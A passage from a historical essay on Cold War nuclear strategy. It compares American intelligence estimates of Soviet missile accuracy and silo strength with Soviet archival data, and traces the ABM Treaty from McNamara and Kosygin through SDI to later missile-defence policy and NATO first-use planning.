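2. The president still has submarines and bombers, but he has lost the only weapons that could destroy the remaining Soviet silos.
3. He can attack Soviet cities, but the Soviet Union has enough missiles left to destroy American cities in return.
4. He therefore gives in. Soviet leaders who expect this can press their demands without firing anything.

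With ten warheads each, 210 missiles would deliver 2,100, about two for each American silo. The "window of vulnerability" was the period when such an attack would be possible. It would open in the early 1980s, when American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have missiles accurate enough to destroy silos. It would close in the mid to late 1980s, when the United States planned to field new silo-destroying missiles of its own, including a large ICBM called the MX.

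This argument repeated Schlesinger's choice between suicide and surrender on a larger scale, and it was weak even if the numbers were right. American intelligence estimated in 1980 that the submarines and bombers could still destroy more than 70 percent of the Soviet economy's value. Soviet leaders would have had to risk their country on the assumption that a president who had just lost his missile fields would not retaliate. They would also have needed hundreds of missiles to work almost perfectly when fired together, although they had tested only a few at a time.

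In 1983 the Scowcroft commission, a presidential panel on strategic forces, reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. It recommended putting the MX missile in existing Minuteman silos, although the vulnerability of those silos had been the main argument for building it.

### What Soviet tests showed

Podvig checked the American numbers against Kataev's papers. The most important number was the circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half of the warheads are expected to land, because a silo will usually survive unless a warhead lands close to it.

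In 1974 American intelligence put the CEP of the first Soviet MIRVed missiles at about 470 metres, too inaccurate to threaten many silos. It thought the next generation might reach 280 metres in the early 1980s. In the outside review of 1976, Team B argued that the missiles were more accurate than the agencies thought. The agencies resisted at first, but their later estimates generally used about 400 metres. The Senate Intelligence Committee's report, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, credited Team B with some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions. But according to Kataev's papers, the real CEP was 650 to 700 metres, so Team B had moved the accuracy estimate further from the truth.

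American analysts made a more serious error after October 1977, when the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of its three MIRVed missiles. They apparently mistook these for the next generation, which they had not expected until the early to mid-1980s, and estimated their accuracy at 220 to 280 metres. Soviet designers had improved the guidance and the stage that releases the warheads, but Soviet tests showed a CEP of about 350 to 430 metres. The Soviet Union decided to develop missiles accurate to 220 metres only in 1983 and began deploying them in 1988. American analysts corrected part of the error in 1985, when they revised their estimate for the SS-19 from about 220 metres to about 390.

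These differences had a large effect on the threat to American silos. A common approximation for the chance that one warhead destroys a silo is

$$P = 1 - 0.5^{(R/\mathrm{CEP})^2},$$

where $R$ is the lethal radius, the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo. The real value depends on the warhead's yield and the silo's strength, and the 300 metres used here is only an illustration. With a CEP of 250 metres, one warhead has a 63 percent chance of destroying the silo and a 37 percent chance of failing. Two warheads both fail about 14 percent of the time (0.37 × 0.37), so together they destroy the silo about 86 percent of the time.

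| CEP | One warhead destroys the silo | Two warheads destroy the silo | Silos left out of 1,000 after two warheads each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 metres, near the US estimate for the improved missiles | 63% | 86% | about 140 |
| 400 metres, near the Soviet test results | 32% | 54% | about 460 |
| 700 metres, the least accurate of the first MIRVed missiles | 12% | 22% | about 780 |

The table's figures hold only if every warhead works. If only 85 percent do, as Podvig assumed in his own calculation, the chance of destroying a silo with two warheads falls from 86 to 79 percent at 250 metres and from 54 to 47 percent at 400.

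American intelligence reported in its estimate for 1981 that two warheads per silo would already destroy 75 to 80 percent of the Minuteman force, and would destroy about 90 percent by the mid-1980s. Podvig calculated from the actual yields and mix of missiles in the Soviet force that the Soviet Union had barely reached the capability estimated for the early 1980s by 1991, the year it collapsed.

Podvig's figures are somewhat uncertain. Soviet engineers recorded the maximum error, which he divided by 2.3 to estimate CEP. The test flights covered about 6,300 kilometres, while a missile aimed at an American silo would have flown 8,000 to 9,000, so accuracy in a war might have been worse. On the other hand, simple models like his tend, if anything, to understate what an attacker could do. When Podvig put the American figures for accuracy and yield into his model, he got the American results,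 so the disagreement comes from the data about the missiles rather than his method.

American analysts also overestimated how many Soviet missiles would survive an American attack. Some estimated that Soviet silos could withstand blast pressures of 5,000 pounds per square inch (psi), and others put the figure at 15,000 to 25,000 psi. Kataev's papers give much lower figures.

| Blast pressure the silo could withstand | Silos in 1979 | Silos in 1985 |
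|---|---|---|
| 1,500 psi | 334 (24%) | 424 (31%) |
| 900 psi | 284 (20%) | 284 (20%) |
| 450 psi | 200 (14%) | 110 (8%) |
| 150 psi or less | 580 (41%) | 560 (41%) |

In 1978 American intelligence estimated that about 650 Soviet ICBMs would survive an American first strike. It projected that by 1988 about 670 would survive, while a Soviet first strike would leave the United States with no more than 17 ICBMs. Podvig estimates that about 300 Soviet ICBMs would have survived in 1979, and he expects that number to have fallen as the United States deployed more accurate missiles. Soviet planners had at least as much reason to worry about their silos as American planners did.

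Soviet planners had the test results and used a figure of 350 to 400 metres for the accuracy of their missiles. They could hardly have believed around 1980 that they could disarm the American missile force, and the window of vulnerability mattered only if they believed this. Poor accuracy doesn't prove peaceful intentions, since the Soviet Union might have wanted to destroy American silos but lacked the technology. Better accuracy was a main aim of the improved missiles.

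### What Soviet officials said about superiority

Tsygichko, a former General Staff modeller, told Hines that after the Soviet Union reached parity in the early 1970s, its political leaders sought nuclear superiority, with the support of the commission that ran the arms industry. He said that Moscow officially adopted parity as its goal only after 1985. General Danilevich said the Soviet Union had sought superiority "just as the U.S." did, though more often in numbers than in quality. Kalashnikov, formerly of the rocket forces' science committee, thought that the Soviet Union had achieved superiority in launchers, silo protection, explosive yield and range.

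If these witnesses are right, Team B identified the Soviet aim correctly, and Garthoff and Brown were wrong to think that Moscow had accepted parity. But Team B linked superiority to winning a war, while the witnesses said Moscow wanted it because parity could not last. They thought a technical advance by either side could upset the balance, so a country that stopped at equality would soon fall behind. According to Kataev, Soviet analysts calculated that greater accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal by the early 1980s. Burr and Savranskaya also attribute the Soviet effort to a belief that the United States was trying to keep its lead.

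Soviet plans limited this ambition. Podvig found that plans drawn up around 1970 called for 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and no increase for the rest of the decade. In 1981 and 1982, American intelligence projected constant growth, to about 10,000 warheads by 1988. The Soviet Union seems to have kept close to its plan. Podvig's deployment figures for 1985 total between 6,100 and 6,500 warheads, depending on whether one counts each older cluster of three warheads, which could not be aimed separately, as one or three.

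That was nearly three times the number of warheads on American ICBMs in the mid-1970s, so a Soviet officer could fairly call it superiority on land. But the United States still had more strategic warheads in total, many of them at sea. Burr and Savranskaya report that cost and geography led Moscow to prefer heavy land-based missiles. The same plan could therefore look like an attempt to gain superiority or like compensation for weakness at sea.

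Gray offered a cultural explanation for the build-up that did not assume a Soviet plan to win. In his view, a continental power with vulnerable frontiers and nearby enemies had learned to keep very large forces and to take whatever advantage its rivals allowed. The Soviet war machine "lumbers rather than thrusts and parries", he wrote, and its spending had grown by roughly 4 percent a year under Brezhnev. The United States spent heavily after shocks such as the Korean War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and less in between. Gray thought steady Soviet momentum and American neglect had made American missiles vulnerable, and that their vulnerability was not clear evidence of a Soviet drive for superiority.

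This explanation accounts well for Brown's puzzle about the budgets, but less well for which weapons the Soviet Union built. Gray called it "incontestably" false that Moscow chose its strategic weapons to offset American threats to Soviet forces. Evidence that has emerged since suggests that offsetting those threats was one of Moscow's main concerns. One design bureau proposed mobile missiles in the early 1960s because American weapons were becoming more accurate, and the stronger silos of the 1970s were also meant to protect missiles from attack. Gray also traced much of the steady growth to five-year plans and a commitment to keep arms factories and their workers busy, which are features of Soviet institutions more than beliefs about the use of force.

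### More missiles than the military wanted

Hines made the strongest case that the arms industry drove the build-up. His witnesses said that the factories and their ministries had more power than the officers, whereas American analysts generally assumed that officers decided what weapons they needed and factories supplied them. Brezhnev had come from the defence industry, and he avoided decisions that would hurt any powerful group, such as choosing between the SS-17 and the SS-19. According to General Nikolai Kravets, who worked on missile procurement for the rocket forces, the Soviet Union had up to 12 types of ICBM in service at once. Kalashnikov repeatedly proposed cutting the number to two or three, but Ustinov refused because he was worried about unemployment.

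Industry became even stronger in 1976, when Ustinov, who had been running it, became defence minister. General Gareev said the military realised it "had been taken over by the enemy". With Ustinov's approval, the General Staff lost the directorate that placed orders for weapons. Danilevich recalled that Ustinov would scold the industrialists but eventually give in to them.

Kataev told Hines that Aleksandr Makarov, who directed a large missile plant, visited Ustinov and asked him to take a few dozen more missiles. Ustinov asked what the army would do with them. Makarov asked how else he was supposed to feed his workers, and Ustinov took the missiles.

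Many of the extra missiles went into storage. Efim Liuboshits, an analyst at the rocket forces' institute, wrote in 1991 that studies from 1979 had found ten times as many missiles in storage as the forces needed for alert duty. The navy at times had as many as eight sets of some missiles, when one and a half sets per submarine would have been enough. American analysts had believed such spares would let Soviet forces reload and fight a long nuclear war, but some may have been built mainly because the factories kept running.

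Podvig also concluded that the inertia of the arms industry was the main cause of the build-up. He found that Moscow chose its three MIRVed missiles largely to satisfy the design bureaus and to save money on converting silos. His study does not fully corroborate Hines's because it relies heavily on the papers of Kataev, who was also one of Hines's main witnesses on the industry. But Podvig also used histories written by the design bureaus and interviewed other officials.

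Andrew Marshall, whose Pentagon office had sponsored Hines's research, wrote in a September 1995 memorandum that he was not entirely satisfied with the report and that Hines had left the contractor before finishing it. Marshall did not say what was missing, but Burr and Savranskaya conclude from the memorandum that he was not persuaded that the arms industry had determined the size of Soviet forces.

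There are good reasons to share his doubts. Many of the witnesses were officers who had lost budget fights to the industrialists. Kataev's testimony is harder to dismiss, because he had worked for the party department that promoted the industry's interests. But his own papers show about 1,400 deployed ICBMs every year from 1976 to 1990. If the factories had controlled the size of the force, it should have grown. They could apparently make the government buy missiles but not deploy all of them.

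Hines concluded that competition with the United States drove the quality of Soviet weapons, while industry drove the quantity. The figures support a narrower claim, that industry explains the variety of missiles and the surplus in storage better than it explains the force aimed at the United States. Competition explains the growth in deployed warheads, the part of the build-up that most frightened Americans. That growth came from MIRVs, which the Soviet Union developed in response to American ones and deployed within a few years of them. Podvig attributes the increase mainly to the wish to have more warheads left for retaliation.

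Hines also thought that Soviet production would have continued at much the same pace even if the United States had cut its own programmes. That is plausible for factories whose managers worried about feeding their workers, but less so for MIRVs or for the work on survivability, which American missiles had made necessary.

Domestic politics affected the American programme as well. Carter's plan for 200 MX missiles was a compromise between the Air Force and Senator Thomas McIntyre, who opposed a force large enough to look capable of a first strike, so a Soviet analyst could not have inferred American nuclear doctrine from the number 200.

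The strongest evidence for a cultural explanation is the Soviet belief that equality was unsafe. Danilevich and his colleagues described it as a settled assumption, and it lasted for more than a decade after the two sides reached parity. But many Americans felt the same way. During the scare over the window of vulnerability, American politicians were alarmed by the prospect of being behind in one category for a few years, even though the United States still had more strategic warheads than the Soviet Union.

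## Missile defence and the ABM Treaty

Strong silos and spare warheads gave a country a way to retaliate after an attack, but both governments also tried to shoot down the attacking missiles. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tracks incoming warheads by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. The Soviet Union intercepted a ballistic missile in 1961, before the United States did, and by 1966 it was building a system around Moscow that Americans called Galosh. In 1967 Soviet Prime Minister Kosygin defended such systems as more humane than offensive missiles, but in 1972 his government signed the ABM Treaty, which banned most of them.

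### McNamara's argument

In late 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an American system called Nike-X, with a light defence of the whole country and stronger protection for 25 cities. Congress had just voted money to prepare for production, for the first time since 1959. McNamara, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, advised against trying to protect cities from a heavy Soviet attack. His reasoning had five steps:

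1. The United States deters a Soviet attack because its forces can absorb a first strike and still do unacceptable damage in return.
2. The Soviet Union needs the same ability, for the same reason.
3. If an American defence threatened that ability, Moscow would have to expand its offensive forces until it recovered it.
4. Moscow could do this, because an attacker can add warheads and decoys and can concentrate them on whichever targets it likes.
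5. The United States would therefore end up no safer. An attack would be no less likely, and a war would do about as much damage as before.

McNamara knew how an attacker would respond to missile defences because the United States was already responding to Soviet ones. It had spent about $1.2 billion over five or six years on decoys and other aids to get its missiles through them. It also planned to build Minuteman III, an ICBM with three separately aimed warheads.

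The Moscow system shows how easily an attacker could overwhelm a missile defence. McNamara expected it to have 96 launchers by 1970 or 1971, at a cost of at least $15 million for each interceptor on its launcher, or about $1.4 billion in all. If every interceptor destroyed one warhead, 32 Minuteman IIIs would exhaust them, and the warheads from the 33rd would meet no defence unless crews could reload in time. The United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers, according to McNamara's "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967). An interceptor with a nuclear warhead might destroy more than one target, but American intelligence judged that the system could not cope with a very heavy attack. It also did not cover all the directions from which American submarines could fire.

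The second step was the most open to challenge. McNamara assumed that Soviet leaders needed what American leaders needed, the kind of reasoning that Team B later called mirror-imaging. But he also relied on an assumption about Soviet culture in the same memorandum, citing "past Soviet predilections for defensive systems" when he told Johnson to plan for a Soviet ABM system around the major cities by the early 1970s, at a cost of $20 billion to $25 billion. The Soviet Union never built it. In this case, assuming that Soviet leaders would reason like Americans produced a better forecast than extrapolating from past Soviet habits.

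Although McNamara objected to some kinds of missile defence, he thought a limited system costing about $4 billion might hold American deaths from a 75-missile Chinese attack below two million. In a September 1967 speech, he warned of a nuclear "action-reaction phenomenon" and also announced that the United States would deploy an ABM system against China (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967).

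### Kosygin's objections

Kosygin had already heard a crude version of the American argument and disliked it. In London in February 1967, he told British ministers that it was "obscurantism and misanthropy" to ask why anyone should build defences when offensive weapons were cheaper. American notes of the conversation, in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), record him attacking a philosophy of "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He said that if all countries perfected their defences, they would neutralise nuclear war. But he also said he fully understood how one side's defences stimulated the other's offence, and that he did not want to develop ABM systems because they were very costly.

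In June, Johnson brought McNamara to meet Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey. Benjamin Read summarised their exchanges in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*. Kosygin said that offensive weapons, not ABMs, were the main cause of tension. Over lunch McNamara proposed limiting both. Kosygin answered that he would agree if the Americans would consider offensive and defensive weapons together, which McNamara had just proposed. Two days later Kosygin still thought Washington wanted to discuss "defensive systems only", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He also said that the two governments should first discuss Vietnam and the Middle East.

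By the time of Glassboro, Soviet officials had been arguing among themselves about ABM limits for more than a year, which complicates the impression of a clash of strategic cultures between an American who trusted retaliation and a Russian who trusted defence. Timerbaev (2023), who was a young diplomat in the Soviet Foreign Ministry, recalls the dispute in *On Libya Antimissile defense*. American officials had been suggesting since January 1964 that both sides give up ABM systems. Timerbaev's superior, Kirill Novikov, thought that an effective defence was virtually impossible and that trying to build one would provoke the Americans into adding missiles. He had Timerbaev collect the American approaches and take them to Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, who asked the party leadership for a thorough review.

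The designers of the Soviet system resisted. Aleksandr Shchukin, one of its main advocates, summoned Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times and asked him sarcastically, "how can one forbid defense?" Even so, on 18 March 1966 Moscow told its ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, to explore a package limiting both ABMs and offensive weapons. The American official he approached was unenthusiastic.

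Timerbaev wrote long afterwards and makes some errors about the American side, such as dating the US deployment of MIRVs to the mid-1960s, several years too early. But Dobrynin's remarks support Timerbaev's account of a divided Soviet government. In an August 1967 conversation published by the National Security Archive, Dobrynin told an American official that opponents of an agreement could raise technical arguments that a diplomat could not dispute. The official took him to mean the Soviet military. Kosygin's speeches about humane defence were therefore declaratory policy and a poor guide to what his government would accept.

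### From Safeguard to the treaty

In July 1968 the two governments announced that they would negotiate on offensive missiles and defences together. Soviet-led forces then invaded Czechoslovakia, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) did not begin until November 1969, in Helsinki. By then Richard Nixon was president and wanted his own ABM system, Safeguard, with 12 sites.

*The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr 2001) shows how far Nixon's White House was from McNamara's reasoning. In May 1969 Kissinger advised Nixon that an ABM ban was "probably not in our interest", because it would improve the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate after an American first strike. He doubted that a president facing heavier retaliation would be as resolute in a crisis. Kissinger still hoped to reduce the Soviet ability to retaliate, which McNamara had treated as something the United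 States could not remove.

Congress was reluctant to pay for Safeguard, which survived in the Senate in August 1969 only because the vice president broke a tie. In April 1970 the American delegation offered to limit each side to a single site around its capital. Burr suggests that Nixon and Kissinger may have expected Moscow to refuse, which would have helped them get money from Congress. The Soviet delegation showed interest, and in August it firmly endorsed the idea. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, worried that if this leaked, Congress would be even less willing to fund Safeguard. The Soviets later proposed that the treaty explicitly ban national missile defences, and the Americans readily agreed.

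Nixon and Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) in Moscow on 26 May 1972. These were its main terms:

- Neither side could deploy a defence of its whole territory or lay the basis for one.
- Each side could have two ABM sites, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each.
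- Neither side could develop, test or deploy ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.
- Neither side could give other weapons, such as anti-aircraft missiles, the ability to intercept strategic missiles. Any new early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward.
- Each side would check the other's compliance with its own satellites and other technical means, and neither would interfere with them. A joint commission would deal with questions about compliance.
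- The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

A 1974 protocol reduced the number of defence sites allowed to one per country. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow. The United States kept one at Grand Forks, North Dakota, to protect missile silos, but Congress soon shut it down. A hundred interceptors could stop only a small part of either arsenal. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, each country in effect left the other's retaliatory missiles able to penetrate its defences.

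### Why Moscow changed its mind

Some scholars think Soviet leaders learned from Americans. The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued in *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) that a community of American experts with a common theory of nuclear war created the understanding of arms control that both governments came to share. Matthew Evangelista of Cornell University emphasises contacts between scientists. A reviewer in Physics Today credited his book *Unarmed Forces* with a powerful case that such contacts influenced even the Soviet state.

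Much of this contact took place at the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides had discussed nuclear weapons since 1957. In *Arms Control Physics*, Frank von Hippel describes conversations in 1964 in which Americans argued that ABM systems would fail against a determined enemy and set off a race between offence and defence. The Americans proposed a treaty, and two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, then helped persuade their government.

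Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, found Soviet evidence for this account in Millionshchikov's papers. A draft report to the leadership of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, dated September 1972, lists the ABM Treaty among the agreements that grew out of Pugwash proposals. Millionshchikov had taken part in these exchanges and was reporting their results to his superiors, so he had a reason to exaggerate. Evidence from before the treaty is more persuasive. According to the Sakharov Foundation's *Sakharov's Advice on ABM Defense*, the physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote to the party's Central Committee in 1967 that the American proposal for a moratorium on missile defence would benefit the Soviet Union too. An agenda that Soviet scientists proposed for a meeting with Americans, apparently late that year, included ways of reducing ABM systems and "keeping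 them thin".

These contacts count against Snyder's view that Soviet officers had no civilian rivals in strategy, because scientists and diplomats did challenge the military and its designers on missile defence. Evangelista even thinks that Soviet scientists had better access to their leaders than American scientists did, because Soviet leaders respected scientists, while American scientists had to compete with other groups for attention. But supporters of the learning account cannot easily show that the ideas came from Americans, since a Soviet physicist could work out for himself that decoys are cheaper than interceptors.

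Another explanation is that Moscow feared losing a race in defences. American technology was ahead in important respects. Nike-X had phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once, and a fast interceptor to destroy warheads after they re-entered the atmosphere. Galosh guided its interceptors with radars that turned mechanically, an approach the Americans had already abandoned because an attacker could overwhelm such radars with targets. At Helsinki the Soviet delegates expressed concern about Safeguard, and when the wider talks stalled in late 1970, Moscow began to emphasise limits on ABMs. Nixon and Kissinger had counted on this concern when they made Safeguard a bargaining chip.

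Fear of Safeguard cannot explain the Soviet approach of March 1966, however, because the United States had not yet decided to deploy anything. It also fits poorly with the bargaining over future technologies such as lasers. A Soviet government afraid of American inventiveness should have been the side most eager to ban them, but Burr's documents show that the American side attached great importance to those limits and got them only after difficult negotiations.

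The evidence for cost and technical failure is more direct. Kosygin complained privately about the expense even while praising missile defences. In August 1970 CIA analysts reported that the Soviet Union had significantly scaled back its plans for defending Moscow. The analysts thought the Soviets had probably recognised that an attacker could overwhelm the system or exhaust its interceptors.

Cost and technical failure probably explain most of the Soviet decision to stop building missile defences, but Moscow could have stopped without a treaty. To want one, it must also have cared about American defences, either because it accepted that they would force it to build more missiles or because it feared that they might work. The dates suggest that the need for more missiles was a concern as early as 1966, and that Safeguard added the fear that American defences might work.

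Any combination of these explanations is hard to reconcile with strategic culture. Soviet interest in missile defence dated from the 1940s, and Americans regarded it as a national trait, yet it gave way within about five years of the first diplomatic approach in 1966. The Americans who signed the treaty also held different beliefs. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty succeeded because it appealed at once to people who wanted disarmament, stability or an advantage over the Soviet Union.

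### Whether signing meant accepting vulnerability

A government might give up missile defence because it thinks mutual vulnerability keeps the peace, or because it sees no way to avoid being vulnerable. Garthoff, who was executive secretary of the American SALT delegation, thought that Soviet leaders had accepted mutual deterrence. His dispute with Pipes over victory depended on the same judgement. The negotiating record supports him. The chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, worried that ABM systems were destabilising. Moscow accepted the smallest deployment on offer and then itself proposed the ban on national defences. The treaty, which Brezhnev signed, repeats McNamara's argument in its preamble, which says that limiting ABM systems would help curb the race in offensive arms and reduce the risk of nuclear war.

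The officers whom Hines interviewed after the Cold War give a different impression. They acknowledged mutual deterrence as a fact but never considered vulnerability desirable. They also thought the balance was too unstable to rely on, and said this was why the Soviets wanted superiority.

The Soviets' habit of saying they would "not allow" an American attack, instead of speaking of deterrence, fits this view. In McNamara's theory, a country is safe because its enemy fears the consequences of attacking, so the enemy's ability to retaliate does no harm and may even make it calmer. An officer whose job is to "not allow" an attack relies on what his forces can do to the enemy, so he values anything that weakens the enemy's attack, including counterforce, shelters and interceptors. He can support an ABM treaty because interceptors don't work, and change his mind if they start to.

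In *The Hidden Side of the U.S.-Russian Strategic Confrontation*, Alexey Arbatov (2016), a Russian arms control specialist and the son of Georgy Arbatov, similarly concludes that Soviet leaders accepted the logic of strategic stability only superficially. They used it to guide arms control but not war plans or weapons programmes, and they never doubted the value of being able to destroy American missiles. McNamara publicly admitted in 1967 that the Soviet Union could destroy the United States even after an American first strike. No senior Soviet official could have publicly admitted that the United States had the same ability, although the leadership recognised that it did. Arbatov also argues that Soviet leaders could not have justified the SALT agreements at home without recognising that nobody could win a global war.

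Moscow therefore accepted in 1972 that it was vulnerable, but did not accept vulnerability as a principle. Much of the American government took the same position. Kissinger had opposed an ABM ban because it would make Soviet retaliation more effective, and American war plans continued to give priority to targeting Soviet nuclear forces. The clearest difference is that Americans debated counterforce openly, in Congress and among outside experts, and this sometimes affected what the Pentagon could buy. Soviet officials had no such debate. Arbatov attributes this to both the Soviet political system and historical tradition, though the political system alone could explain much of it.

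The choice of sites is weak evidence of a deeper difference between the two doctrines. The Soviet Union defended its capital, which suits a state that puts its leadership first, and the United States defended missile silos, which suits a strategy of retaliation. But the Soviets were already building their Moscow defences when the talks began, and Congress had little interest in paying to protect Washington. Kissinger privately admitted that he had "no military rationale" for the silo sites.

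### The two sides change places

In March 1983 President Reagan announced plans for a missile defence programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". He asked whether it would be better to save lives than to avenge them, much as Kosygin had asked in London. Soviet scientists answered with the arguments Americans had made in the 1960s. In a letter that von Hippel (2013) describes, they recalled that American physicists had helped convince senior Soviet colleagues that missile defences would be futile and counterproductive, and asked whether American scientists had changed their minds.

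Studies led by the physicist Roald Sagdeev recommended that Moscow not copy SDI but develop much cheaper countermeasures, according to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev insisted that the American programme stay within the ABM Treaty. Reagan's lawyers reinterpreted the treaty to allow defences to be developed in space, and the Clinton administration later restored the original reading.

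American supporters of SDI thought the Soviet position was hypocritical. The Heritage Foundation's *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?* argued that the Soviets opposed only the American programme while investing heavily in their own defences. The foundation was campaigning for SDI, but its criticism had some merit. The Soviet Union still had interceptors around Moscow, and Soviet officers had never said that defence was wrong in principle. The most likely reason Moscow valued the treaty is that it held back a richer rival with better electronics.

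This suggests that each side favours defences when it expects to be good at them, a rule that fits Moscow well but Washington less so. Soviet leaders praised defences in the mid-1960s, when they were the only ones deploying them, and turned against them as Galosh disappointed and American technology improved. The United States already had the better technology in 1966, but McNamara still advised against a heavy system because he thought the offence would win anyway. Nothing had clearly overturned that judgement by 1983. *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* (von Hippel, 2017) recounts that Sakharov, who returned from internal exile in December 1986, argued publicly that SDI would not work.

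Domestic politics explains the American reversals better than technology does, because the official interpretation of the treaty changed with the administration while the technology changed gradually. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw, and it left in June 2002. His administration called the treaty a relic of the Cold War and said the country needed defences against states such as North Korea and Iraq. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017) argues that the treaty contributed to stability and helped make reductions in both arsenals possible.

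Russian policy has been much steadier, continuing after the Soviet state collapsed. Culture could explain this, but so could Russia's circumstances, which have also stayed much the same. Russia still depends on offensive missiles and expects the United States to lead in defences. In March 2018 Putin presented several new strategic weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile meant to fly around American defences, and said that Russia had developed them in response to the American withdrawal from the treaty. He may have been giving a convenient reason for weapons that Russian designers wanted to build anyway, but McNamara had predicted that Russia would respond to American defences with new offensive weapons.

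Washington has since moved further from McNamara's position. The American interceptors in Alaska and California were meant for small attacks, chiefly from North Korea. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger defence, later named Golden Dome, which would include interceptors in space and is intended to protect the country against Russia and China as well. That May, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping issued a joint statement that called the project deeply destabilising and complained that it ignored the connection between offensive and defensive weapons, which Kosygin had insisted on at Glassboro. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026.

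## First use of nuclear weapons in Europe, before and after 1991

Officers on both sides most often rehearsed a war that would begin in Germany and might stay conventional until one side chose to use nuclear weapons. NATO reserved the right to use them first throughout the Cold War. The Soviet Union renounced first use in 1982, and Russia withdrew that promise in 1993. Between those dates, the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact collapsed, and Moscow went from having the stronger conventional forces in Europe to having the weaker ones. The General Staff, its academies and many of its officers remained in place. The collapse therefore helps test whether Moscow's policy on first use depended on their lasting beliefs, in which case it should have survived, or on circumstances, in which case it should have changed with the balance of forces.

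### Why NATO kept the option

For about a decade NATO relied on massive retaliation, the threat to answer even a conventional attack with an all-out nuclear one. The alliance replaced it with flexible response in December 1967, according to NATO's own history. By then Soviet missiles could reach the United States, which made the old threat hard to believe.

NATO's *MC 48/3*, a planning document of 1969, lists three possible responses to an attack:

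- Direct defence meant fighting at the level the enemy had chosen, which usually meant with conventional forces.
- Deliberate escalation meant raising the level, perhaps with a few nuclear weapons, to persuade the enemy to stop.
- General nuclear response meant large-scale nuclear strikes.

NATO did not say which it would choose or when, so that Soviet planners could not calculate the risk of attacking.

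The vagueness of flexible response also held the alliance together. Macintyre, in *NATO nuclear strategy and the adoption of ‘flexible response’*, describes the strategy as a compromise. West Germans dreaded both a failure of deterrence and a long conventional battle, which would take place on their territory. The British partly shared these fears. Washington wanted stronger conventional forces to delay a nuclear decision. Flexible response let Bonn hope that the threat of early nuclear use would prevent any war, while Washington could hope that nuclear use would come late.

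NATO's exercises suggest that it would have used nuclear weapons first in a war with the Warsaw Pact. According to Heuser's *Military exercises and the dangers of misunderstandings* (2016), WINTEX, a command exercise held every two years, always began with a Pact attack and ended with nuclear use and an armistice. Hines recalled from his service in Germany that NATO exercises routinely had Pact armies reaching the Rhine within days, which forced NATO to use nuclear weapons first or face catastrophe. Soviet officers who expected NATO to use nuclear weapons first were therefore right about its plans.

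### What the Soviet models showed

In the 1960s, the General Staff expected armies on the offensive to advance 20 to 30 kilometres a day with conventional forces alone and 40 to 50 with nuclear support.

Tsygichko, the military modeller, described simulations from the early 1970s that contradicted this. Analysts modelled a Soviet front, a group of several armies, against a NATO army group, and varied the share of the nuclear arsenal that the two sides used to see when operations would break down. At 2 percent, all operations stopped for two days while the surviving commanders tried to regroup. The models predicted that using 20 to 25 percent of the nuclear weapons in Europe would destroy whole armies and throw millions of tons of toxic material into the air, causing an ecological disaster. Strikes on all of NATO's airfields would have contaminated Eastern Europe and parts of the Soviet Union.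 General Gareev separately told Hines that movement would have stopped for several days.

East German records of a 1980 exercise show one Warsaw Pact front with 840 tactical nuclear weapons, 2 percent of which is about 17. The exercise came several years after the models, which may have counted weapons differently. But on this scale, even a strike small enough for American planners to call limited could have halted a Soviet offensive.

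Soviet planners also expected heavier casualties than American planners did. They had concluded, partly from tests on dogs, that a blast pressure of 7 pounds per square inch would kill people, while American scientists put the average lethal pressure at 40. This difference in data made Soviet officers less optimistic about a nuclear battlefield than a reader of their manuals would have guessed.

Tsygichko said that the General Staff accepted the findings, which undermined the case for new nuclear weapons in Europe. The party's Central Committee rejected them, ordered the modernisation to continue and told the officers to plan for war with tactical nuclear weapons. Burr and Savranskaya attribute the contradiction to official ideology, which still held that a nuclear war could be won. The arms industry's interest in new weapons is an equally plausible reason. Neither explanation supports the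 idea that Soviet officers were culturally attached to nuclear weapons, since the officers in this account doubted the weapons' value.

### To the Rhine without nuclear weapons

If nuclear weapons would stop an offensive, the General Staff needed a way to win without them. In the late 1970s and early 1980s it developed the Strategy of Deep Operations, which General Danilevich and his colleagues set out in a three-volume directive. The aim was to reach the Rhine with conventional forces alone, and it had several stages:

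1. Aircraft, conventionally armed missiles and airborne troops attack NATO's airfields, air defences, command posts and nuclear storage sites, doing the job that earlier plans had given to a mass nuclear strike.
2. Concentrated conventional fire opens gaps in NATO's front line.
3. Fast armoured and airborne groups drive through the gaps into the rear, and the main forces follow.
4. Within the first few days, Pact forces capture most of NATO's tactical nuclear weapons, before the allies can agree to use them and before American reinforcements arrive in strength.

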